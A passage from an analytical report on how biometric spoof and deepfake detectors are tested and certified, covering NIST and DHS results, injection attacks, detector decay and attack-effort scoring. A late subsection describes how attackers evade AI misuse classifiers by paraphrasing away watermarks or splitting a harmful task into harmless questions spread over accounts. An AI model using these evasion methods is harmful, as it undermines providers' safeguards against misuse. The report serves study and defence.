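Face spoof detectors have a shorter public record. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 detectors from 45 developers for NIST, the US standards agency. The detectors were passive: they judged an existing image or video without asking the user to do anything. The tests used about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones, and covered nine types of attack.

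Developers could have prepared for all nine, since every one was described somewhere in public. NIST originally meant to keep the whole list secret to discourage tuning. After seeing the results, it named the types that several developers detected well and kept the rest anonymous. For impersonation, where the attacker wants to pass as someone else, the best results on still images were:

| Attack type | Fakes missed if 1% of genuine images fail | Genuine images rejected if 1% of fakes get through |
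|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photo or tablet, edges and hands in view | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or tablet, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Each figure is the best result from any of the 82 detectors on that row, and no single detector achieved them all. Even the best detector would have had to reject a fifth of genuine images to stop 99% of type 4 attacks. For evasion, where the attacker only wants to avoid being recognised, the best detector missed 62% of type 4 attacks when set to reject 1% of genuine images.

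The two photo rows are relevant to how a laboratory should define a species. They contain the same attacks, but the images in the second row are zoomed in so that the picture's edges and the attacker's hands are out of view. Every detector did worse on the zoomed images, some much worse. Presumably they had learned to look for hands and edges, which an attacker can hide by moving the photo closer to the camera.

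These rates are out of date, since the detectors are from early 2023. More recent figures come from two evaluations for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which used volunteers at a test site in Maryland. The first, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), tested liveness detection in 2024. It covered 15 passive products and six active ones, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, DHS wanted each product to miss fewer than 3% of attacks and reject fewer than 3% of genuine users, and it grouped the fakes into classes A, B and C by sophistication. DHS counted each active product separately on iPhones and Android, which made 12 combinations. Ten met the limit for class A attacks, but only six did for classes B and C. None met the limit for genuine users, and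 their rejection rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%.

DHS had described the 21 products in its RIVTD assessment as broadly representative of the state of the art. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. But Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one product had an 88% error rate on screens and printouts, the simplest fakes. The median error rate was 2%.

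Results from the follow-up, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), came out in 2026 and covered six active and 12 passive products. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active products but only one of the passive ones kept missed attacks within the limit. That passive product, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active product missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit for false rejections.

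A detector that blocks the hardest class of fakes can still miss too many easier ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive product blocked all attacks in class C, the hardest class. But Paravision's was the only passive product within the limit for missed attacks, so Aware's must have let through too many of the easier fakes.

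DHS published the results under codes, so they can be linked to certificates only where vendors have come forward. The evidence therefore doesn't support reading the spread as the failure rate of certified products. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the product that missed no attacks came from Identy.io. The company's iBeta Level 2 letter for version 6.3.0 also records no successful attacks, but it is unclear whether DHS tested that version.

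Incode, another vendor, advertises that it has passed iBeta's Level 3. It also reports the second-lowest rate of missed attacks among RIVR's passive products, but that rate still exceeded the DHS limit. Here too, the two tests may have covered different versions of the product, and they used different fakes. It is unknown whether most of the other products had a certificate at the time.

A test can also leave out ordinary conditions of use. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, asked 634 volunteers to take selfies and ran the images through nine commercial passive detectors, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users. Seven detectors rejected fewer than 3% of users on all three phones in office light with staff on hand. Four did so when an app took the picture by itself, and only one did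 in dim light. One detector went from rejecting nobody on an iPhone to rejecting 66% of users.

Howard and colleagues used no fakes, so how often attacks are accepted in dim light remains unknown. But a bank that loses two thirds of its evening customers will ask the vendor for a looser threshold, and the certificate for "indoor office light" covers only the old threshold.

### Fake data behind the camera

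In every attack described so far, the attacker presents something to a sensor. Injection attacks bypass the sensor, so they fall outside ISO/IEC 30107, which limits a presentation attack to the "presentation of an artefact or of human characteristics to a biometric capture subsystem". NIST also excluded them from its 2023 evaluation, but noted that they had recently become a particular concern on personal devices.

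Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, says attackers have a reason to switch to injected video because good liveness detectors now easily spot a screen in front of the camera. An injected video has no screen edges or glare to give it away, and little or no loss of picture quality. If Carta is right, better presentation attack detection increases the share of injection attacks. A detector's success against one attack species would then raise the weight, in the sum at the start of this section, of another species that its certificate leaves out.

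CEN, the European standards committee, published the specification CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024 and revised it in 2026. Its editor, Carta, runs a French test laboratory. The specification separates the method of delivering fake data from the content of that data. Delivery methods include software that imitates a camera, a video capture card, a phone emulator, and code that swaps the images as they pass through the app. The content can be a stolen recording, a face swap, a blend of two faces, or a fully synthetic face, and its realism depends on the generator.

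The defences divide in the same way. An app can check for tampering with the camera or look at the session's metadata, and some newer cameras could sign their images. Separately, a detector can search the picture for traces of manipulation, or the service can ask for a random action that a recording won't contain. If the system rejects a session when either kind of check fails, the acceptance rate is a product:

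acceptance rate = (chance that the delivery goes unnoticed) × (chance that the content then passes as genuine)

As a hypothetical example, if 10% of face-swap attacks get past the delivery checks and 40% of those fool the spoof detector, the overall success rate is 4%. A new virtual camera that the app can't detect would raise that rate to 40%, even with the same face swap. A perfect face generator would raise it to 10% if the delivery checks still worked as before. A laboratory that reports only the 4% can't tell the buyer which of these two changes to worry about.

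Carta lists six delivery methods and six kinds of content, which makes 36 pairs, not counting the versions of each tool. CEN/TS 18099 doesn't require 150 attempts at each. The tester looks for an attack that gets through, checks that it can be repeated, and rates how much effort it took. The three levels of testing require different numbers of attacks and days of work. A pass therefore means that a laboratory found no repeatable attack in the time it had, which is different from measuring an error rate. Carta acknowledges the limits of this result and adds that no system is without vulnerabilities.

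One track of LivDet's 2025 edition gives a small example of what injection makes possible. Orrù and colleagues made tiny computed changes to images of fake fingers. They assumed no knowledge of the entrants' software, so they used a substitute detector to work out the changes. For one casting material, JIIOV's detector missed 31% of the fakes before the changes and 78% after. An attacker could use these changes directly by injecting the altered image files, but not by pressing a fake finger on the glass.

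### How long the tests took to arrive

The delay between a new attack and a common test for it has varied a lot:

| Attack | Known by | First common test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial fingerprints | 1998, when fakes fooled four of six scanners | First LivDet competition, 2009 | 11 years |
| ScreenSpoof moulds | 2020, in a research paper | LivDet 2021 | 1 year |
| Injected face data | 2021 at the latest | CEN/TS 18099, November 2024 | At least 3 years |

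The ScreenSpoof delay is short because the competition's organizers had invented the attack themselves and didn't need anyone else's agreement to add it.

For injection, 2021 is a cautious starting date, because that year the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI launched a certification scheme for remote identity checks that required penetration tests with injection attacks. The threat must have been plain before then. The scheme also shows that a single agency can act much faster than a standards committee. The European standards project began in September 2021 and took a little over three years. German, Spanish and EU documents dealt with injection in some form, but they shared no test plan, and laboratories could write their own.

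Work on ISO/IEC 25456, the international version of CEN/TS 18099, started only in January 2025, in a joint group of cybersecurity and biometrics experts. In April 2025 Carta still described it as a future standard. A published test method also protects nobody until somebody requires its use, and Carta then expected the next revision of the European rules for identity checks to make tests under CEN/TS 18099 mandatory.

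How much harm this delay has done depends on how common injection is, and the public figures are poor. Carta cites a 783% increase in 2024 from iProov, which sells face verification, and a 200% increase in 2023 from the research firm Gartner, but neither figure comes with a starting level. A 783% increase multiplies the number of attacks by 8.83. If injection had been 0.1% of all attacks and the number of other attacks stayed constant, its share would now be about 0.9%. If it had been 5%, its share would be about 32%. With the 1% and 50% acceptance rates from the Tarnwick example, the overall acceptance rate would be 1.4% in the first case and 16.5% in the second. To tell these cases apart, a bank would need its own count of attacks by route, including successful ones, which are the hardest to count.

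## How better generators weaken detection

In the Tarnwick example, each species' acceptance rate stayed constant and only its share of the attacks changed. If a species is made with a generative model, its acceptance rate may not stay constant for long, because each new version of the model can change the pictures or voices that reach the detector.

### Traces of the generator

Most detectors of synthetic images and voices look for artefacts, the traces that a production method leaves in its output. Developers train a neural network on a collection of genuine and fake examples, and it learns whatever differences separate the two in that collection. In a face swap, the difference may be an edge where the new face meets the original head. In synthetic speech, it is often a mark left by the vocoder, the component that turns a computed description of speech into a sound wave.

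Some of what the network learns is unrelated to whether an image is fake. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* that training collections mostly hold real photographs as JPEG files and generated images as PNG files, so a detector can score well by recognising compression marks. To measure the effect, they saved the same real and generated images in several ways and tested every combination.

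AUROC, the usual measure in this field, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For eight of the ten trained detectors in this test, swapping the formats of the real and generated images changed the AUROC by between 0.06 and 0.36 on average. The AUROC of a detector called NPR fell to 0.13 in the worst combination, so it usually rated the genuine image as more suspicious than the fake.

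### Unfamiliar traces and vanishing traces

A new generator may leave traces that were absent from the detector's training data, or it may leave hardly any because its output is closer to genuine data. In both cases, more fakes get through. An operator can tell the cases apart by retraining the detector with examples from the new generator. If its performance recovers, the traces were unfamiliar. If a well-built detector still can't separate the new fakes from genuine data after training on plenty of them, the generator may leave few traces to detect.

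*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a clear case of a detector missing deepfakes with unfamiliar traces. It tests detectors on two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and deepfake videos. A detector trained on version 1.1 had an AUROC of 0.997 on that version but 0.902 on version 2.0, where it passed many deepfakes as real. A detector of the same design trained on version 2.0 scored above 0.99 on that version, so the newer deepfakes still contained plenty of evidence that they were fake.

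Retraining a detector to catch a new attack can weaken it against others. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) covers FOICE, which generates a voice from a photograph of a face. Its speech lacks the usual vocoder marks, and existing detectors fail on it. A little extra training on FOICE samples quickly fixes this, but the retrained detectors often become worse at catching other methods they haven't seen. A laboratory would therefore have to repeat the old tests on the retrained detector as well as test it on the new attack.

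Traces vanish partly because developers train generators to match genuine data. *RealGen* (2025) describes a more direct method, which rewards an image generator during training when detectors rate its images as realistic. How completely traces can be removed depends on the subject. For *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025), researchers trained copies of one generator and one detector on image collections of differing complexity. Generators learn highly structured or repetitive images almost perfectly, leaving few traces to detect. Faces are much more complex, though a portrait against a plain wall is presumably easier to learn than a street scene.

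### A ceiling for every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) worked out how much worse even the best possible detector performs as the traces that distinguish fakes disappear. They used total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of possible inputs, between the probability that a fake falls in the set and the probability that a genuine input does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

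Suppose that face images show very smooth, fairly smooth or normal skin. The shares are 40%, 40% and 20% among fakes, and 10%, 30% and 60% among genuine images. The set of very smooth images contains 40% of fakes and 10% of genuine images, a difference of 0.3. Adding the fairly smooth images raises these shares to 80% and 40%, a difference of 0.4. No other set has a larger difference, so TV is 0.4.

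A detector at a given threshold also picks out a set, namely the inputs that it blocks. Its detection rate is the probability that a fake falls in this set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a genuine input does. TV is the largest difference for any set, so:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The bound on AUROC follows from this. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, x, as the threshold moves. The curve can't rise above x + TV, and it can't rise above 1. The area under x + TV from x = 0 to x = 1 − TV is (1 − TV²)/2, and the remaining strip, where the ceiling is 1, has an area of TV. Adding them gives:

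AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate | Most fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 25% |

With a TV of 0.9, a detector that rejects 1% of genuine users lets through at least 9% of fakes, even if its AUROC is 0.995. FIDO's limits allow a product to accept at most 7% of the fakes of a species and reject at most 5% of genuine users. Its rejection rate must therefore be at least 93% − 5% = 88 percentage points higher for fakes than for genuine users, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.88. If a better generator brought TV below that, no vendor could meet both limits for that species, however much data or computing power it had.

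Whether TV shrinks as generators improve is harder to establish. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small language models on artificial text for which they could calculate TV exactly, and it fell as the models grew. They also compared human text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. There are too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The estimated TV again fell with model size. But merging words into groups can only hide differences, so the true distances are larger than these estimates by an unknown amount.

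For video, *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) connects TV to FID, a standard score of how closely generated images resemble real ones (lower is better). Under certain assumptions, TV is at most √FID ÷ (2σ), where σ describes how the features of the images are spread. Better generators have lower FID scores, so the upper limit on detection falls. But this bound covers only the features that one particular network extracts. A detector that examines something else, such as noise from the camera's sensor, could do better, and fakes that look flawless to a person may still have a TV close to 1.

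### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but consider it too pessimistic in practice, because a detector often has more than one sample to judge. They give the example of a social media account, where it might be possible to classify a few hundred posts together even if a single post is impossible to classify.

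Suppose a trace appears in 60% of fake clips and 40% of genuine ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance between fake and genuine clips is then 0.2. A detector that blocks every clip with the trace is useless, because it catches 60% of fakes but also rejects 40% of genuine users. If the detector has 25 independent clips from each source and blocks the source when most of them have the trace, it catches 85% of fake sources and rejects 15% of genuine ones. With 100 clips per source, it catches 97% of fake sources and rejects under 2% of genuine ones.

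In general, the total variation distance (TV) between two collections of n samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, as long as the TV for a single sample isn't zero. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/TV², so reaching that accuracy takes about 400 times as many samples at a TV of 0.01 as at 0.2. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two.

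The formula assumes independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for related samples, which requires more of them. Neighbouring pixels in an image are closely related, so a million of them provide far less information than a million independent samples. Similarly, ten presentations of one mask provide less information than presentations of ten masks. An earlier analysis, *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (2019), treats each of the roughly one million pixels in an image as a separate sample, which makes even a tiny difference per pixel look easier to detect than it is.

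A person who opens a bank account in somebody else's name may send only one short video. The bank could try to pool sessions from the same attacker, but it would first have to work out which ones belong together, and the attacker can change phones and identities between them. By the time it had enough sessions, some of the fakes would already have succeeded. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) adds that single samples are difficult because genuine people differ from each other, and a detector has no baseline for someone it hasn't seen before. This applies to a student's only essay and probably to a new customer's only selfie.

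### Deepfakes from 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of older detectors on newer fakes. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possible fakes during 2024, on social media or on the detection site TrueMedia.org. A team of seven labelled each item as real or fake, using fact-checkers' reports and original sources where they could. The researchers ran nine open-source detectors on the material, then retrained each one on 60% of it and tested the retrained versions on the other 40%.

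| Detector | Medium | AUROC in its original tests | AUROC on 2024 material | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
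| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

None of the nine did much better than guessing on the 2024 material, and AASIST did worse than guessing. The audio detectors recovered most of the loss after retraining, so their problem was mainly unfamiliar material. Unfamiliarity also seems to be the main reason video detectors struggled with videos made with diffusion models, a newer type of generator. Before retraining, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on diffusion videos than on other videos, and retraining cut the gap to 5.4%.

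Two of the three image detectors barely improved after retraining, but this may reflect poor retraining rather than vanishing traces. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used the approach behind UFD with better training settings and reached 81% accuracy on the same benchmark. Chandra and colleagues had reached 63% with that approach, and the best commercial image detector in their study reached 82%. Several serious attempts to retrain a detector must therefore fail before anyone can attribute the failure to the generator.

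The fall from the original tests also overstates the effect of better generators. Users tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages, and much of it was very unlike the older test sets. Even after retraining, the audio detectors' accuracy was about 18% lower on clips with background music, and they missed more fakes. An attacker can add music to the output of any generator, old or new.

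The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video and 89% on audio. The audio figure overstates their accuracy, because when the labelling team couldn't tell from a clip's sources whether it was real, it labelled the clip fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed that it was.

### Synthetic voices

ASVspoof is a series of contests for voice detectors, similar to LivDet for fingerprints. Its results are often given as an equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector's threshold is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. In one task of the 2021 edition, the best entry had an equal error rate of only 1.32%. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports that entries in the deepfake task did well on the data that teams could use to check their progress but notably worse in the final evaluation, which suggests that the teams had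 fitted their detectors too closely to the earlier data.

The next edition, ASVspoof 5, used harder attacks. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) explain in *ASVspoof 5* that volunteers contributed attacks and tried them on stand-in detectors, and that the organisers included adversarial attacks, which add changes designed to mislead a detector. The training set has recordings from 400 speakers and fakes from eight text-to-speech methods. The evaluation set has 737 other speakers and 16 other attacks, with 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. The organisers also compressed recordings in various ways, as a phone network would.

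The attacks badly weakened the organisers' baseline detectors, but the entries did much better. This result, like LivDet 2017's, is evidence that developers can prepare for attacks they haven't seen, at least when they know such attacks are coming.

*AUDETER* (2025) reports that existing detectors lose accuracy on newer text-to-speech systems, and that none performs consistently well. Results also vary with the collection of genuine speech used, even when the fakes come from the same generator. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that detectors that focus on the content of speech do poorly on generators built on language models, while a different design handles those but does poorly on another kind of generator. It also reports nearly perfect results for a commercial detector that it promotes, which calls for some caution. But the finding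 that different detectors fail on different generators fits the other evidence, and it means that a single average loss of accuracy for each new generation of generators wouldn't describe any particular product.

### Older detectors against newer generators

Many benchmarks test a detector on generators it hasn't seen but ignore their release order, so the detector may have trained on newer generators than those in the test. A laboratory that wants to know how long a certificate will stay valid needs to train the detector on older generators and test it on newer ones. AI-GenBench, a benchmark described in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025), does this with 36 generators from 2017 to 2024.

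Several recent studies make it possible to compare detectors' results on older and newer generators. Xu and colleagues ran published detectors on seven standard image benchmarks and on eight sets with images from recently released generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduces a detector called FOX and compares it with rivals retrained on the same images. The comparison uses 33 generators, 14 of them released after December 2024.

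| Detector | Older or general test | Newer test | AUROC, older or general | AUROC, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on DeepSpeak 1.1 | DeepSpeak 1.1 | DeepSpeak 2.0 | 0.997 | 0.902 |
| B-Free, as published | Standard benchmarks | Latest generators | 0.959 | 0.671 |
| PROBE | Standard benchmarks | Latest generators | 0.987 | 0.796 |
| OmniAID v1 | Standard benchmarks | Latest generators | 0.942 | 0.900 |
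| SaySee | Standard benchmarks | Latest generators | 0.997 | 0.963 |
| B-Free, retrained | All 33 generators | 14 newest | 0.916 | 0.888 |
| SPAI, retrained | All 33 generators | 14 newest | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| FOX | All 33 generators | 14 newest | 0.961 | 0.934 |

Losses range from nothing to 0.29. PROBE scored higher than OmniAID on the standard benchmarks but much lower on the latest generators, so a high score in a fixed test doesn't predict how well a detector will last. B-Free appears twice and lost far less after retraining. The tests differ, but this again suggests that the losses come from the training data rather than from fakes without traces. Xu and colleagues also grouped results by the generators' release dates. One trained detector fell from 0.992 on generators from 2022 or earlier to 0.788 on those from 2026, about 0.05 a year. Another method still reached 0.950 on the 2026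 generators.

Xu and colleagues did not train their own detector, SaySee, on fakes. It uses a model that has learned to match pictures with descriptions, and measures whether a picture fits phrases such as "an AI-generated image" better than "a real image". The simplest version of this idea scores 0.557 with an older model of this kind, barely better than guessing, and 0.957 with a newer one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer model has seen more AI-generated pictures. If so, SaySee also depends on exposure to fakes, and its underlying model will eventually need replacing.

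The good results show that current image generators still leave traces. Rearranging the AUROC formula gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)), so SaySee's AUROC of 0.963 implies an average TV distance of at least 0.73 in those test sets. Part of that distance may come from differences in subject or file format, and an attacker could remove part of it.

A detector can be inaccurate at a fixed threshold even when its AUROC is still fairly high. On one of the recent sets, SaySee had an AUROC of 0.875, but its accuracy at the preset threshold was only 58.8%, with real and fake images weighted equally. Its scores still separated real from fake images fairly well, but the threshold was wrong for that set. A certificate applies to one threshold, so an operator using the preset one would get 58.8% accuracy on that set.

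The most pessimistic estimate comes from Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*. They fed six datasets to small detectors in order of release, from 2018 to 2024, and tested each detector on the datasets still to come. Average AUROC on future datasets stayed close to 0.5 for every training method. The best result on the next dataset was 0.594, and the advantage over guessing shrank by a factor of 0.54 with each further step:

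AUROC after k further steps ≈ 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54ᵏ

After three steps this gives 0.515. But the datasets range from small face-swap videos to general pictures made with Stable Diffusion, so each step changes much more than just the generator. The same small detectors reached up to 0.96 when trained on all six datasets together.

Newer training data isn't always better. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) compares three detectors, each trained on a collection from a different year (2019, 2021 or 2025). The detector trained on the 2019 collection, which contains a variety of forgery methods, matched or beat the others on many tests, including recent ones. The detector trained on the 2025 collection did poorly on older fakes. The variety of methods in the training data seems to matter at least as much as the data's age.

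When detectors do decline, they mostly miss more fakes rather than reject more genuine images. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports this for social media images from 2023 to 2025, and *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) identifies missed fakes as the main risk when detectors trained on older art generators are applied to images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. This decline is hard for a bank to notice, because customers complain when they are rejected but nobody complains about an accepted fake. The bank's false positive rate can stay at its certified level while the attack acceptance rate rises.

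### Harmful requests and the same ceiling

The bound holds for any two distributions, so it also covers harmful and harmless exchanges with an AI model. But better generators don't make these two distributions converge in the same way. A fake face can come to have every property of a genuine picture, because only its origin makes it fake. A person who wants instructions for making a nerve agent must still end up with those instructions, however cleverly a model has written the request.

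Suppose a share b of harmless exchanges have answers containing the kind of instructions an attacker wants. Every successful attack has such an answer, so the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of successful attacks and harmless exchanges is at least 1 − b. If b is 0.1%, TV is at least 0.999, however much the attacker's language model improves.

Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased AI-written articles that carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of articles that the watermark detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, although human raters gave about 70% of the paraphrases high marks for preserving the content. Paraphrasing removed the evidence of who wrote the text but mostly preserved the content, which is what a misuse classifier looks for.

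In principle, this gives misuse classifiers better prospects than spoof detectors. A high TV means that an ideal classifier could tell the two groups apart, but a real one may still miss harmful instructions written in a code or an obscure language. Retraining should help with this, because the difficulty is that the traces are unfamiliar. A classifier that reads only the request has worse prospects, since an attacker can make a request look harmless even when the answer is harmful.

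In some areas b is also large. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find the flaw in the same piece of networking code, and the right answer is the same for both. The text carries almost no information about which of them is asking, so TV is close to zero, and the provider has to choose between blocking the engineer and helping the criminal. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it decided to block some coding requests that are probably harmless.

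An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions that are each harmless. No single exchange then falls in the harmful set, so the lower bound on TV no longer applies to any of them. Chakraborty and colleagues' reply is useful here to the provider, which can look at everything an account has asked, but it works less well against an attacker who spreads the questions over many accounts.

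## How cheaper tools make ratings of attacker effort out of date

A new generator can weaken a certificate by making fakes easier to produce, even if they are no harder to detect. Many certificates cover attacks only up to a certain level of effort, so a product can be certified even though a known attack that takes more effort gets past it. If a free tool later automates most of the work, the same attack falls within the level that the certificate is supposed to cover.

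### Counting effort in points

Evaluators call the effort behind an attack its attack potential. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators, awards points for five factors and adds them up:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for limits of two to six months, and 19 beyond that |
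| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge is rated critical when only a few people at the developer have it. The window of opportunity is rated easy when the attacker needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product. Standard equipment includes anything the attacker can readily download, while very sophisticated software written for the purpose may count as bespoke.

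The total places the attack in a band, and a successful attack limits the level of resistance that the product can claim:

| Total | Attack potential required | Highest level still open to the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 (resists Basic attackers) |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 (resists Enhanced-Basic) |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 (resists Moderate) |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 (resists High) |

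The developer chooses the certification level before the evaluation. The product fails if a single attack within that level succeeds. If a successful attack takes more effort than the level covers, the evaluator reports it as a "residual vulnerability" but doesn't fail the product. Evaluators don't have to look for such attacks, so some are never tried. At VAN.4, for instance, they aren't expected to test for attacks that require more than a Moderate attack potential.

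Common Criteria warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

### Rescoring a face swap

Suppose that the vendor of Tarnwick Face Login applies for a VAN.3 certificate, and the evaluator tries a real-time face swap. Software lays the victim's face over the attacker's in live video, so the attacker can blink or turn when the app asks. The swap gets in. With invented but plausible scores, its rating might change like this as the tools improve:

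| Factor | Specialist builds the tool | Published code and instructions | Off-the-shelf app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to two weeks: 2 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
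| Total | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Attack potential required | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |

In the first column, Tarnwick passes at VAN.3 because the swap takes a Moderate attack potential, which is more than a VAN.3 product has to resist. Once somebody publishes the code, the swap's rating drops one band, and an evaluator would have to fail Tarnwick at VAN.3. After the app comes out, Tarnwick couldn't qualify for any level. The video, the detector and the swap's success rate are the same in all three columns.

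The level on a certificate doesn't show how close the product is to losing it. The swap scores 15 points, two above the Enhanced-Basic band, so lowering the required expertise from expert to proficient would by itself bring it into the band. An attack that scored 19 would have to lose six points to get there, but a buyer would see VAN.3 in both cases.

A single tool can also lower the scores for several factors at once. Common Criteria notes that attackers with little expertise usually can't make much use of equipment, but that this may not hold when other people create easy-to-use tools and distribute them freely. A face-swap app lowers the scores for time, expertise and equipment, which supplied 14 of the original 15 points. The app wouldn't change the score of an attack that earned its 15 points by requiring critical design information (11) and several dozen copies of a device to experiment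 on (4).

### Effort levels at FIDO and iBeta

The FIDO Alliance assumes that an attacker needs only public information about a consumer product and can easily buy one to examine, so its effort levels leave out two Common Criteria factors, knowledge of the design and access to the device. It sorts fakes by the remaining factors (time, expertise and equipment) and by how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data.

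On the Common Criteria scale, the most demanding Level A fake would score about 1 point, for easy access. The most demanding Level B fake would score about 9: 1 for a week's work, 3 for proficiency, 1 for access and 4 for specialised equipment. The conversion is rough because FIDO took its factors from a biometric version of the scale, but it suggests that all 14 species in a FIDO test fit into the lowest Common Criteria band. The face swap would have been outside the FIDO test when a specialist had to build the tool, and probably still outside it when the code came out. With the app, it would belong in Level A, which also includes printed photographs.

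The Alliance says that the level of an attack may change as information about how to carry it out spreads, and that it will update its requirements accordingly. In August 2023 it added deepfake videos to Levels A and B. Its entry for voices may need a similar update. The Alliance still lists a "sophisticated voice synthesizer" as an example of Level C, which the test leaves out, and assumes that the attacker needs long, high-quality recordings of the victim. FOICE, which generates a voice from a photograph of a face, needs no recordings of the victim.

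iBeta's levels use the same idea, with a price limit. At Level 1, which represents attacks by a layman, iBeta allows materials worth up to $30 per species, a tenth of the $300 limit at Level 2. Vendors often attribute these levels to the ISO standard, but they belong to iBeta's own programme, as VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* points out.

At Level 3, which so far covers only faces, iBeta gives its testers more time to plan each attempt carefully, though that time is still limited. They can use custom-made tools such as hyper-realistic masks and tailor the surroundings to the product. A sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, adds that artists made pieces to imitate the movements that active systems require. Yoti was the first company to pass, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric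 liveness*.

A limit on the price of materials partly adjusts as attacks get cheaper. If the materials for a certain mask fall from $400 to $250, the laboratory can start using it at Level 2 without changing any rule. A product that passed the year before was never tested against that mask, yet its letter shows the same level as the letter for a product tested after the price fell. The price limit hardly matters for software, because a free face-swap app uses no materials. Only the limits on time and skill can then keep a fake out of Level 1, and the app reduces the time and skill needed to make one.

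### How smart-card evaluators revise their ratings

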